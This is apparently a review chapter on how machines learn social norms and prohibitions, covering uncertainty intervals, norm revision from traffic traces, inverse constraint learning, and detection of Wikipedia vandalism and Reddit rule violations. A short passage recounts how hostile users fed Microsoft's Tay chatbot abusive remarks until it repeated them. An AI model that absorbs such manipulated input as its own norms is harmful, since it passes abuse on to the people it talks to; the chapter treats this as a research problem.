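A visitor who hears people talking at a library's checkout desk might conclude that talking is allowed, although it may be forbidden among the shelves. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, give each norm a context and an interval that shows how uncertain the learner is. The intervals come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that doesn't require prior probabilities. The lower end is the support for the norm, and the upper end is 1 minus the support against it.

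In one example, an agent gives the obligation to be quiet in a library an interval of 0.9 to 1, so it is confident in the norm. It gives the prohibition on talking 0.3 to 0.6, which is weaker and less certain. A single probability of 0.5 could mean that the agent has no evidence or that it has plenty of conflicting evidence. An interval distinguishes these cases because it starts at 0 to 1 and narrows as evidence accumulates.

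Each new piece of evidence can move both ends of the interval. Suppose a learner asks people whether talking is permitted in the library, and gives each answer a weight of 0.2 and its previous belief a weight of 0.8. The first "yes" changes the interval from 0–1 to 0.2–1. If the next person says "no", it becomes 0.16–0.8. After ten people who all say "yes", it is about 0.89–1. After ten who alternate, starting with "yes", it is about 0.40–0.50, which is correctly narrow because there is plenty of evidence, and near the middle because there is little agreement.

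The order of the answers also matters because recent ones count for more. If the same ten answers start with "no", the interval is about 0.50–0.60. This weighting helps the learner follow norm drift, but it also gives extra influence to whoever spoke last. The designer can choose different weights, for example to trust a librarian more than a child running between the shelves.

Sarathy and colleagues used answers from an online study in which 360 people judged whether actions such as reading, talking or walking were permitted, required or forbidden in pictured scenes. Their learner was therefore given people's judgments of each action. A robot that only observed somebody walking across a boardroom would first have to work out whether the walk was acceptable there, which is the harder part of learning by observation.

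### One person's rule or everyone's

Suppose one regular visitor to the park hates kites and shouts at everyone who flies one. Cranefield and colleagues' method allows for punishments that come from personal values, but it assumes they are equally likely after every step, whereas this visitor shouts only at people flying kites. With the settings used in the simulations, three of these shouts would multiply the method's estimated odds that kites are banned by nearly a million.

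Savarimuthu and colleagues separate personal norms, which rest on one individual's beliefs, from social norms, which a group expects its members to follow. A newcomer can ask other visitors about kites, or at least count how many different people object. Cranefield and colleagues suggest improving on this by giving less weight to an agent that often punishes others known to be trustworthy.

Alcaraz reviews which problems existing norm-mining methods can solve. He finds a range of ways to identify norms from observation, and several to separate personal from social norms, mostly by comparing agents or asking them. How to separate them when only one agent can be observed remains an open problem. This matters in practice because, as he points out, people have many personal norms, and a method that cannot set these aside is a poor choice for learning from people.

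Alcaraz also examines whether a method can detect that a community contains groups with different norms. If cyclists and walkers in the park follow different norms, averaging over everyone could produce a norm that neither group recognises. Some researchers have proposed clustering agents that behave alike, among other approaches, but these are hard to apply to large communities. None of the methods Alcaraz reviewed learned from audio or video, which a robot in a real park would have to rely on.

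### Learning a bad norm correctly

The computer scientist Taylor Olson objects that a system that learns a community's prevailing norms will learn its bad ones too. The agents that refused to move when facing east show a harmless version of this. A more serious example would be a town with racially segregated park benches, where a newcomer would see nearly everyone comply and the few violators punished. Any of the methods above, working properly, would lead the newcomer to conclude correctly that the norm exists, but its existence would not make it acceptable.

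Olson's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to learn from its conversations. Users fed it racist and abusive remarks, it began to post similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Tay is a better example of manipulation than of learning prevailing norms, because the users who taught it were a hostile minority. Better sampling might have protected Tay, but it would not help in the segregated town, where a machine would learn the same norm even from a perfectly representative sample.

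Olson proposes moral guard rails, which are basic prohibitions that the designer fixes in advance and that testimony and observation cannot overturn. Within these limits, the system can still learn local conventions, such as where to queue or how much to tip.

Somebody has to choose the guard rails, and people disagree about morality as well as manners. Broad prohibitions also need interpreting. A ban on harming people, taken literally, would stop a robot nurse from giving injections. If the designer exempts harm that people accept for good reasons, the robot has to learn which reasons count, and it may learn this from the community whose norms the guard rail was meant to check. Narrow prohibitions are easier to apply but cover only the wrongs that somebody thought of. The system also cannot correct the designer's mistakes through learning.

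The model by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan can accommodate such limits because it separates an agent's belief that a norm exists from the penalty the agent assigns to violating it. A designer could let a robot learn about the segregated benches, so that it can predict how people will react, but set the penalty for breaking that norm to zero. The robot would then know the norm without being motivated to follow it, though the designer would still have to decide which norms to treat this way.

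## Learning a prohibition from records with and without violations

The newcomer in the park saw some people break the rules and others punish them for it, but many records contain less information. A road authority may know which trips ended badly but not which drivers broke a rule, and a robot's builders may have recordings only of careful experts who never broke one. Researchers have studied both situations mathematically, and comparing them helps show whether a learner needs examples of forbidden conduct.

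### Prohibitions that start and stop

Many prohibitions apply only for a while. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, write such a norm as three parts, (C, P, D). The condition C switches the norm on, P describes what it then forbids, and the deadline D switches it off. In their example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a highway must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh:

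(a car in km 2, faster than 70 km/h, km 7 reached)

A trace is a recorded sequence of states, here one for each kilometre. It violates the norm if C is true at some step i, P is true at the same or a later step j, and D is true at no step from i to j. These are the top speeds in three trips:

| Vehicle | km 1 | km 2 | km 3 | km 4 | km 5 | km 6 | km 7 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
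| Car A | 90 | 65 | 68 | 70 | 66 | 69 | 95 | complies |
| Car B | 60 | 65 | 78 | 66 | 60 | 62 | 65 | violates |
| Truck | 85 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | complies |

Car A goes fast only before the norm starts and after it ends, so it doesn't violate the norm. Car B exceeds the limit in the third kilometre, and one such moment is enough for a violation. The norm doesn't cover trucks.

An obligation has the same three parts, but an agent violates it by not doing the required act before the deadline. For example, a driver who parks may have to pay before leaving the car.

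### Fitting a norm to every label

Given traces that somebody has labelled good or bad, the learner must find a condition, a forbidden state and a deadline such that every bad trace violates the resulting norm and no good trace does. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, proved that this problem is NP-complete, for obligations as well as prohibitions. Checking a proposed norm against the traces is easy, but with every known method, the time needed to find one grows very rapidly with the size of the problem in the worst cases.

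The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a set of traces. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the solver must choose truth values that satisfy all of them at once. The traces use a state s and a state t. The bad trace (s, t), together with some short good traces, forces s to be the condition and t to be the forbidden state, so only the deadline remains to be chosen. Each variable then gets two more states, such as x-true and x-false:

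- The good trace (s, x-false, x-true, t) forces at least one of the two to be a deadline, because otherwise the trace would violate the norm.
- The bad trace (s, x-false, t, s, x-true, t) prevents both from being deadlines.
- The good trace (s, x-true, y-false, z-true, t) forces at least one state from the example clause to be a deadline.

A norm that fits these labels therefore gives every variable a truth value and satisfies every clause. Any fast general method for finding norms would also solve the puzzle quickly. With only 30 variables, there are more than a billion ways to choose the deadlines.

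People often have a norm they accept and want the smallest change that makes it fit new data. This problem is also NP-complete, because it becomes the original problem when there is no limit on how much the norm can change. These are worst-case results, and a particular set of traffic records may be much easier to learn from.

Sometimes no conditional norm can separate the good traces from the bad ones. Suppose the trace (s₁, s₂, s₃) is good and (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃) is bad. They differ only in how long the vehicle stays in s₁. A conditional norm cannot depend on that duration, so it classifies both traces the same way. If each state covers an hour and s₁ means "parked", no such norm can express a one-hour parking limit. The designer would have to add the time since parking to the description of each state.

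### Revising a speed limit from traffic data

DDNR (Data-Driven Norm Revision), the method in the 2022 paper, aims to make an existing norm more accurate rather than perfect. Accuracy is the share of traces that the norm classifies correctly, by permitting those labelled good and forbidding those labelled bad.

DDNR generates candidates by either weakening, strengthening or altering the current norm. It might weaken the example norm by raising the limit to 75 km/h or ending the restriction at the fifth kilometre, or strengthen the norm by lowering the limit to 65 km/h or including trucks. When it alters a norm, it can change each part in either direction. It takes the new speeds and places from the recorded traces, considers only the eight nearest to the current norm, and keeps the most accurate candidate.

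Dell'Anna and colleagues tested DDNR on ten kilometres of highway in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Each of 100 simulations enforced one randomly chosen speed norm on 1,500 cars and trucks. Three-quarters of the drivers always complied, and the rest drove as fast as they could. A trip was labelled good if the vehicle's CO₂ emissions stayed below 100 grams per second and it finished in under 450 seconds, which requires averaging more than 80 km/h. DDNR received the labels but not these criteria.

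The original norms had an average accuracy of 54%, hardly better than forbidding nothing, since about 53% of the trips were good. Weakening the norms raised the average to 56%, strengthening them raised it to 75%, and altering them raised it to 78%. Altered norms picked at random from the candidates scored only 51%, so the improvement came from using the labels to choose among the candidates.

The altered norms also averaged 78% on trips that came from the same simulations but had not been used by DDNR. They averaged 59% on trips from a simulation with no norm in force, compared with 50% for the original norms. A quarter of the altered norms scored 38% or less on those trips.

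One likely reason is that a norm changes the traffic it regulates. Suppose a limit of 20 km/h has caused a jam that makes every trip take too long. A limit of 10 km/h would score 100% because it would classify all those trips as violations, but enforcing it would make the jam worse. Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that DDNR can propose only stricter norms in such a case, although the designer should relax the limit. They suggest collecting trips under several norms and under no norm. Their experiments measured how well the revised norms sorted recorded trips and did not test whether enforcing those norms improved traffic.

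When there are two norms, improving each one separately can make the pair worse. In a test with a speed limit and a minimum distance, an average of 690 out of 1,500 trips were good trips that both original norms permitted. This number fell to 641 when the norms were revised separately, but was 695 when the two revisions were chosen together. Both methods raised the number of bad trips that both norms forbade from about one to more than 300.

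### A collision is not a violation

Traffic rules often aim to prevent collisions, but they have to forbid something the driver controls, such as high speed, rather than collisions themselves. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that whether a driver collides also depends on other road users and the weather.

A "collision" label doesn't show whether the driver broke the law. A driver who obeys every rule can still hit a deer, and a drunk driver may get home safely. DDNR designs norms that would serve an aim, so its results don't show which norms are already in force. If the labels were a court's verdicts, the same search would look for an existing norm.

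Rare outcomes make the difference worse. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 trips involve drunk drivers and five of those end in a crash, while nine of the 900 sober trips do. The crash rate is 5% for drunk drivers and 1% for sober ones. Yet a ban on drunk driving matches only 896 of the labels, because it forbids 95 trips that ended well and permits the nine sober crashes. Forbidding nothing matches 986. A learner that maximised accuracy would therefore permit drunk driving. Dell'Anna and colleagues used fairly balanced data and note that designers can substitute another measure if one type of error matters more than the other.

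### The expert who avoids a shortcut

If every record shows lawful conduct, the records never contradict the hypothesis that everything is permitted, so the learner needs other evidence that a prohibition exists. Inverse constraint learning uses the expert's goal to predict what an unrestricted person would have done, and treats differences from the expert's actual conduct as evidence of a prohibition. Oren and Meneguzzi compared plans in a similar way, but without accounting for how efficient each plan was.

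Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraint that makes the expert's conduct most likely. Consider a walker in a small park:

| Top left | Top middle | Top right |
|---|---|---|
| Middle left | Centre | Middle right |
| Start | Lawn | Goal |

The walker moves up, down, left or right, never visits a cell twice, and loses 2 points of reward per step. Eleven routes lead to the goal. The shortest crosses the lawn in two steps, but the expert always takes four, going up, through the centre and back down.

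The method assumes that people usually choose routes with a high reward but sometimes don't:

P(route) = e^R / Z

R is the route's total reward, and Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted routes. A constraint removes routes, which reduces Z and makes the remaining routes more likely. The best constraint removes as much probability as possible without removing any route the expert took.

| Forbidden cells | Routes left | Probability of the expert's route |
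|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | 1.7% |
| top middle | 4 | 1.7% |
| lawn | 4 | 94.8% |
| lawn and top middle | 1 | 100% |

Forbidding the lawn explains nearly all of the expert's conduct. Forbidding the top middle cell as well improves the fit a little, and in general the best fit comes from forbidding everything the expert never did. Scobee and Sastry avoid forbidding too much by adding constraints one at a time and stopping when the next one brings predicted and observed conduct only slightly closer. With the threshold from their experiments, the method would forbid only the lawn.

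The stopping rule also makes the method miss real prohibitions. If the top middle cell were a flower bed that nobody may enter, the method would not detect the ban, because hardly anyone crossing the park would go there anyway. Similarly, in Scobee and Sastry's test on a 9-by-9 grid, the walkers were heading from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the algorithm failed to detect a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left.

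Sixteen volunteers were also recorded walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm had learned the reward from earlier walks through the empty space. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three empty cells as obstacles.

The method requires every demonstration to be free of violations. One expert who cuts across the lawn is enough to remove the prohibition, whereas Cranefield and colleagues' Bayesian newcomer would have treated that crossing as weak evidence against it. Scobee and Sastry's "constraints" also include physical limits. In their car example, a speed limit rules out driving above 100 km/h, and a weak engine rules out accelerating faster than 4 metres per second squared. A driver never does either, so the records don't show which limit is a rule and which is physical. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*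 (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the approach to actions with uncertain results, where the method also has to estimate how much risk the expert tolerates.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

Nobody can list every route through a real kitchen or city. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, replace the list with a game between two algorithms. One trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the other chooses a constraint. Let J(π, f) be the average total of a quantity f that policy π accumulates. With r for the reward, c for the constraint's penalty and π_E for the expert's policy, the two steps are:

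- policy: maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c)
- constraint: choose c to maximise the sum of J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) over the policies so far

In the park example, the first policy has no constraint and crosses the lawn. The constraint that best separates this policy from the expert penalises crossing the lawn. Under that constraint, the next policy avoids the lawn and takes the expert's route, so no constraint can separate the two any longer.

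Designers often add randomness to the policy so that it explores. The policy then visits every cell occasionally, and the constraint can penalise every cell that the expert never entered. Such a constraint would work for this walk but fail for others, because a walker who wanted to reach the top middle cell would be unable to.

Kim and colleagues address this by using several tasks that share the same constraint. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. In the park, a second expert might walk along the top row from left to right. Together, the two experts enter every cell except the lawn, so the learner can forbid only the lawn. An earlier paper, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), also used tasks with a shared constraint. Its method guarantees an underestimate of the forbidden region, so its errors treat some forbidden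 things as permitted.

Learning the constraint with certainty requires far more evidence. Kim and colleagues show that the demonstrations identify it if there are as many distinct expert policies as combinations of state and action, and each expert would have done better without the constraint. This small park, with four moves in each of nine cells, would need 36 policies. The researchers regard exact recovery as a distraction in realistic problems and prove a weaker result. With enough rounds, the method finds a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint hardly any more than the expert does, even if the expert is not very good at the task. But this guarantee covers only the demonstrated task, and a learner can meet it without identifying the norm.

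The game can also learn rules whose requirements change over time. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, write constraints in temporal logic, which can express "wait until the light turns green". This comes close to a conditional norm with a deadline. Their algorithm generates new formulas by combining and mutating existing ones. A formula gets no credit if it rejects any expert demonstration. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the learner's own attempts it rejects, so those attempts serve as negative examples. In four simulated tasks, the learned constraints led to fewer violations than those from rival methods.

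### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even a perfect learner may not recover the prohibition the expert had in mind. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider an expert who drives through a forest without hitting a tree. They prove that inverse constraint learning recovers the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, not just the collisions themselves. Engineers call this larger set the backward reachable tube.

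Suppose a van travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall and has no room to turn, it can no longer avoid hitting the wall, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

A driver who avoids every collision must also avoid every doomed state, because each one leads to a collision. Avoiding every doomed state also rules out collisions, because they count as doomed states themselves. The two prohibitions therefore have exactly the same best policies, and no number of perfect demonstrations would be enough to distinguish them.

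The rest of the proof assumes that the expert varies its routes enough to visit every safe state occasionally. A learner without any constraint visits every state. The constraint that best separates them compares how often each visits a state s:

c(s) = log(learner's frequency / expert's frequency)

This value is infinite when the expert's frequency is zero, which is the case in every doomed state and no other. With several tasks, each safe state only has to be covered by at least one expert.

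Qadri and colleagues checked the result on a simulated car that had to pass a round obstacle. They trained it on about 200 combinations of start and goal, once with agile steering and speed control and once with much weaker control. They also directly calculated the doomed states, those from which the car could not avoid a collision. The learned constraints resembled these states in both versions, and the less agile car had a larger forbidden region. The researchers attributed the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations.

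A constraint learned from one vehicle may therefore not suit another. A sports car that brakes at 8 metres per second per second can stop from the same speed in 25 metres. If it learned from the van, it would treat a distance of 30 metres from the wall as forbidden, although it could still stop safely. Qadri and colleagues show that a clumsier vehicle can use a constraint learned from a more agile one if the agile vehicle's doomed states are almost the same as actual collisions. If the original vehicle is only moderately agile, the clumsier one may become too cautious, because it must keep clear of a region that already includes a safety margin.

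The learned constraint therefore mixes the norm with the abilities of whoever followed it. It depends on a van's brakes, for example, even though a law against hitting people does not. As future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate constraint from each of several vehicles with different abilities and keeping only the states that all of the constraints forbid. Combining the van's constraint with the sports car's would reduce the forbidden distance from 40 metres to 25, and adding more agile vehicles would bring the boundary closer to the wall itself.

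The larger set is itself useful for keeping a machine safe. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, used a learned constraint to label simulated runs as safe or unsafe, then trained a filter that corrects dangerous commands. In four simulated tasks, the filter performed about as well as one trained on the true labels. But the method depends on knowing how the expert would have behaved without the constraint. If the expert takes a different route for some other reason, such as to greet a friend, the learner may treat the route the expert passed up as forbidden.

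### Simulated violations

The policy in the game breaks rules while it learns, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a road. Methods that use only stored data avoid this, but the main earlier method still needs records from drivers who may have broken the rule. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents a method that needs only lawful demonstrations.

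The method, CF-KKT, first learns from the demonstrations how the system moves. It then uses two types of evidence. One comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which an optimal solution to a constrained problem normally satisfies. If an expert walks along the edge of the lawn when one step sideways would shorten the trip, the reward alone cannot explain the route, so there is probably a boundary at that edge. Formally, each constraint c ≤ 0 has a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which measures how strongly it affects the route, and λc = 0. A constraint can therefore influence the expert only where the expert is at its limit.

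The other type of evidence comes from small changes to what the expert did. CF-KKT takes a short stretch of a demonstration, alters the actions at random and predicts the result. It also estimates the reward that would follow, so that a small gain now doesn't count as an improvement if it leads to a large loss later. If the altered version does better than the original, the method treats it as a violation. Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is correct if the predictions are exact and the expert does as well as the constraint allows, because such an expert would already have made any permitted improvement.

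The proof shows that at least one step in the altered stretch breaks the constraint, but not which one. CF-KKT therefore trains a neural network to give the stretch a high average penalty, and the network can also penalise harmless steps next to a forbidden one.

Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT on four simulated mazes against methods that also received data with possible violations. They measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, where 1 is a perfect match. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, and the best rival, ICSDICE, averaged 0.425. For every method, they counted the 15% of locations with the highest penalties as forbidden. The comparison therefore shows how well each method located the forbidden region, but not whether it could determine the region's size.

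They also used five simulated robots, including a four-legged one and a hopping one. Policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's. CF-KKT learned its constraints from 50,000 recorded steps of expert conduct, while ICSDICE had another 200,000 steps from less careful policies. In the best case, CF-KKT's policies averaged 2.8 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE's, but their reward was about a tenth lower. On two other robots, CF-KKT's policies earned a higher reward than ICSDICE's.

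The method makes the demanding assumptions that the designer knows the reward, the expert is close to optimal, and the learned model of motion remains accurate a little way from the demonstrations. In a simpler test, the researchers specified the constraint's form for a related method, which then had to estimate only one number from a single demonstration. It placed a boundary that was actually at −3 at −2.98 for one robot but at −2.05 for another, whose demonstrations fitted the conditions for optimal conduct less well.

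### When forbidden examples are necessary

The altered demonstrations in CF-KKT resemble the near misses that helped Bench-Capon's networks, but producing them requires knowing the reward rather than the rule. A learner can therefore find prohibitions without recorded violations if it knows what competent, law-abiding people were trying to achieve and what else they could have done. It can find only the prohibitions that kept those people from achieving their goal as well as they otherwise could have.

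Suppose a park forbids feeding the ducks, and every recorded visitor was cycling through it to work. They would have behaved the same way without the ban, so their records provide no evidence of it. A family that walked past the pond with a bag of bread and didn't open it would provide some evidence, and a fine for feeding the ducks would provide much more.

Lawful traces can also help explain a fine, because everything in them was permitted in those circumstances. If the fined visitor was also cycling on the grass, a lawful trace of somebody cycling there would be evidence that the fine concerned the ducks.

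If the authority labels each visit by its outcome (whether a duck fell ill), DDNR could find a norm about bread that would help the ducks, perhaps with a condition for the time of year and a deadline. But those labels can't show whether the park already has such a norm. The behaviour of careful experts with a known goal can show that something keeps them from feeding the ducks, but not whether it is a by-law, a habit or a fence.

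## Wikipedia vandalism and a rule whose interpretation changes

Wikipedia's ban on vandalism can keep the same wording while the community changes its view of which edits count as vandalism. Thiago Freitas dos Santos, Nardine Osman and Marco Schorlemmer, of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, have built several systems that learn from labelled edits and are designed to adapt to such changes.

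### Edits, features and explanations

Their main data set contains 32,439 edits to Wikipedia articles. About 7% of them (2,394) are labeled "vandalism", and the rest count as regular. Each edit is represented by a list of features, such as how many swear words it contains. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labeled the edits. The systems therefore learn what those workers considered vandalism, which may differ from what Wikipedia's editors consider vandalism.

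The researchers' first classifier, from 2021, used logistic model trees. Such a tree sorts an edit by asking questions about its features, as a decision tree does. At the end of each branch is a formula that adds up weighted features to give the log-odds of vandalism. Suppose one branch has this formula:

log-odds = −3 + 2 × (number of swear words) + 4 × (share of letters in capitals)

An edit with two swear words and half its letters in capitals gets a score of −3 + 4 + 2 = 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. The system can show the editor that the swear words contributed 4 and the capitals 2. But it would give the same answer to someone quoting a politician's outburst in an article about the scandal, because neither feature indicates whether the words are a quotation.

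*A multi-scenario approach to continuously learn and understand norm violations* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2023) describes a later system that can use language models that read the edit's text. The system explains a verdict with integrated gradients, a technique that moves step by step from a blank input to the real one and adds up how much each word affects the output along the way. The explanations exposed some odd reasoning. For one model, the words most relevant to detecting swearing included "307" and "s".

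### Few violations among many good edits

A classifier that labeled every edit as regular would be right 93% of the time and catch no vandalism. The researchers therefore measure recall, the share of each type of edit that the system classifies correctly.

Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2022), in *Ensemble and Incremental Learning for Norm Violation Detection*, compared two methods that learn from edits as they arrive. Mini-batch learning collects a block of 512 edits, trains on it and then discards it. Online learning trains on each edit immediately.

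A typical block contains about 38 vandalism edits and 474 regular edits. The mini-batch method draws 12 separate groups of 38 from the regular edits and trains an ensemble of 12 small neural networks, each on one group plus all 38 vandalism edits, so that its training data is balanced. The networks then vote. If vandalism becomes so rare that this would require too many networks, the method duplicates the vandalism edits.

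Because online learning has no block of edits to divide up, each network trains on each edit a random number of times, with a higher average for vandalism.

| Method | Vandalism caught | Regular edits accepted | Training time for 512 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch | 90.8% | 89.7% | 4.1 seconds |
| Online | 86.2% | 93.0% | 10.4 seconds |

At these rates, the mini-batch method would catch about 2,170 acts of vandalism in the whole data set but also flag about 3,090 regular edits, so most flagged edits would not be vandalism. Balanced training contributes to this because vandalism makes up half of the training examples. A community that minded false accusations more than missed vandalism could require a larger majority of the networks to agree before blocking an edit.

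### The same edit with a new label

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues are interested in real concept drift, a change in P(y | X), where X is the edit and y its label, so that the same edit now gets a different verdict. Other changes can happen while the norm stays the same. For example, the share of edits that are vandalism may rise during school holidays, and vandals may invent new insults.

Suppose the members of a town's wiki have removed 100 edits that added a nickname to an article about a local politician. They then decide that nicknames are useful and start to accept them. One learner uses every verdict it has received on such edits, while another uses only the last ten. Each removes a nickname if more than half of the verdicts it uses are removals.

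| Acceptances since the change | Removals in the long memory | Removals in the short memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 97% | 70% |
| 5 | 95% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 0% |
| 50 | 67% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | 0% |

The learner with the short memory adapts after five acceptances, while the one with the long memory needs 100. But a short memory also makes a learner more sensitive to labelling errors. If members had mislabelled 30% of the nicknames at random before the change, the learner with the short memory would have given the wrong answer about 15% of the time, and the one with the long memory almost never.

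A system retrained from scratch on its whole archive keeps learning from outdated verdicts unless somebody removes or relabels them. Full retraining also requires a community to store all its data, which can be expensive and may conflict with data regulations. Updating on recent blocks of data avoids the need to store everything and adapts faster. In 2022 the researchers compared their two updating methods with each other but not with full retraining.

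To test adaptation, they first trained both methods on half of the edits. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the 1,197 acts of vandalism in the other half into four groups of similar edits, and relabelled the largest group, 618 edits, as regular. These are the results after training on the second half:

| Method | Remaining vandalism caught | Regular edits accepted | Relabelled edits accepted |
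|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch | 86.5% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Online | 77.9% | 90.3% | 92.8% |

Online learning accepted more of the newly permitted edits but also more of the vandalism that was still forbidden. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues attribute both results to a bias towards the larger class. Online learning was also less stable and took about 12,000 edits to match the mini-batch method's overall recall.

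The test was easier than real norm drift in some ways. The relabelled edits resembled one another, and the method gave them extra weight. Every one of them changed label, whereas members of a real community would disagree for a while. The test also covered only a relaxation of the norm, not a new prohibition.

Both methods check for drift by tracking the ratio of vandalism to regular edits, and they adjust the ensemble or the resampling if the ratio falls sharply. Relabelling roughly halved the ratio, so this check worked. But if a community started accepting nicknames and banned an equal number of promotional links, the ratio would stay the same. The methods would still learn from the new labels, but they wouldn't make the adjustment.

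### What a short memory loses

A learner that discards old verdicts can also forget norms that nobody has changed. For the 2023 experiments on text, one of the researchers reviewed the vandalism and found 639 cases of hate speech, 32 of them racist. With 30,045 regular edits added, a block of 1,024 edits contains about one racist edit on average, and about a third of the blocks contain none. When a network trains on a block without racist edits, it can overwrite the weights that detect racism, and duplicating rare violations doesn't help because the block has none to duplicate.

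Effective enforcement could make this worse. If racist vandals gave up because the system always caught them, the system would stop receiving examples of racist vandalism and might gradually lose the ability to recognise it. Its recent data would look the same as if the community no longer objected to such edits.

The learners in the nickname example avoid this problem by keeping a separate memory for one type of edit. Ten verdicts on racist edits would stay in such a memory until ten more were collected. A rival method, RE-DI, also keeps a buffer of past examples, drawn from the rarer class. However, if the community changes its mind about a type of edit in the buffer, somebody has to correct the old labels.

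Another solution is to store what the system has learned about each type of violation separately. In *Cross-community Adapter Learning (CAL) to Understand the Evolving Meanings of Norm Violation*, Freitas dos Santos, Cranefield and colleagues leave a language model unchanged and insert small trainable networks called adapters between its layers. Each class of hate speech has its own adapter, so updating the one for swearing cannot damage the one for racism. A new class gets a new adapter.

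They also tested whether adapters trained elsewhere would be useful on Wikipedia. The training examples came from a software engineers' chat group, abuse aimed at chatbots, and a collection of hate speech written by people and machines. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of accusations that were correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Class | Trained elsewhere | Trained elsewhere, then updated on Wikipedia | Trained only on Wikipedia |
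|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 35 | 88 | 85 |
| Insults and ableism | 60 | 72 | 65 |
| Sexual harassment | 74 | 91 | 90 |
| Racism | 60 | 89 | 80 |
| Attacks on LGBTQIA+ people | 40 | 90 | 82 |
| Misogyny | 56 | 79 | 49 |

Updating an existing adapter scored higher than training a new one for every class, although the differences for racism and sexual harassment were not statistically significant. The improvement was largest for misogyny, which had only 56 examples on Wikipedia, and smallest for sexual harassment, which had 233, so an existing adapter seems to help most when new examples are scarce. Without an update, existing adapters performed poorly, partly because the communities classified words differently. In the engineers' data, for example, some sexual words were classed as swearing.

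### Communities with different rules

Reddit, a discussion site, allows a broader comparison because each of its communities, called subreddits, has its own rules and volunteer moderators. For *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021), Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues collected cases in which a moderator removed a comment and cited the rule it broke. Their data set, NormVio, has 20,137 removed comments and 31,875 that moderators left up, from 3,234 subreddits.

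Only 55% of the removals concerned incivility or hate speech. Others involved spam, formatting or straying off topic. Perspective, a widely used tool that scores comments for toxicity, missed 42% of all violations. Park and colleagues' best model had an average F1 of 78.6 across nine types of rule.

Giving a model the subreddit's name helped considerably, especially with harassment. In a community for a computer game, a model without the name classified a comment calling another user a "stupid idiot" as harassment. The community had no harassment rule, so its moderators removed such insults under the civility rule, and the model with the name classified the comment correctly. Among the false alarms about harassment that the name corrected, 69% were violations of civility rules. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning which rule local moderators cite rather than what they forbid.

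Later systems include the rule in a language model's input. *CPL-NoViD* (He, May and Lerman, 2024) combines the subreddit's name, one rule and the conversation into a passage that ends with the question of whether the last comment breaks the rule. Its model did better than Park and colleagues' model on NormVio, including on communities absent from its training data.

Moderators have the harder task of deciding which rule, if any, a comment breaks. In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues turned this into a multiple-choice test with 13,371 violations from 1,989 subreddits in nine languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, did only slightly better than a trivial baseline.

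*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested two newer models, Jev and Laya, on PluRule and a set of Facebook policies. Adding similar past cases as precedents raised Jev's exact accuracy by 5 to 22 percentage points when it could choose from all the rules, but Laya benefited much less. Neither model was close to perfect. In one test on large subreddits, a compact version of Jev got 53.6% of cases exactly right, while always answering "no rule broken" would have scored 50%.

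Limiting the choice to rules that similar precedents supported raised that overall score to 58.2%, because Jev cleared many more comments that broke no rule. But Jev identified the right rule for only 28.7% of violations, down from 43.9%.

In *Asking for It*, Samory and Pamfile (2026) trained models to pick the broken rule from a community's full list. The models also worked for communities and rules not in their training data. If a community rewrites a rule, its moderators can therefore give such a model the new text without retraining it.

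That handles changes in wording, which seem to be fairly infrequent. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) sorted subreddits' rules into seven broad types of regime and tracked them from each community's first archived rules to July 2023. Most communities changed regime only once or twice.

A new interpretation is harder to pass on, because no new text records it. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tries to extract the unstated criteria behind Reddit removals. A model could learn a new interpretation from recent precedents, as long as moderators remove the outdated ones from the archive.

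### When moderators disagree

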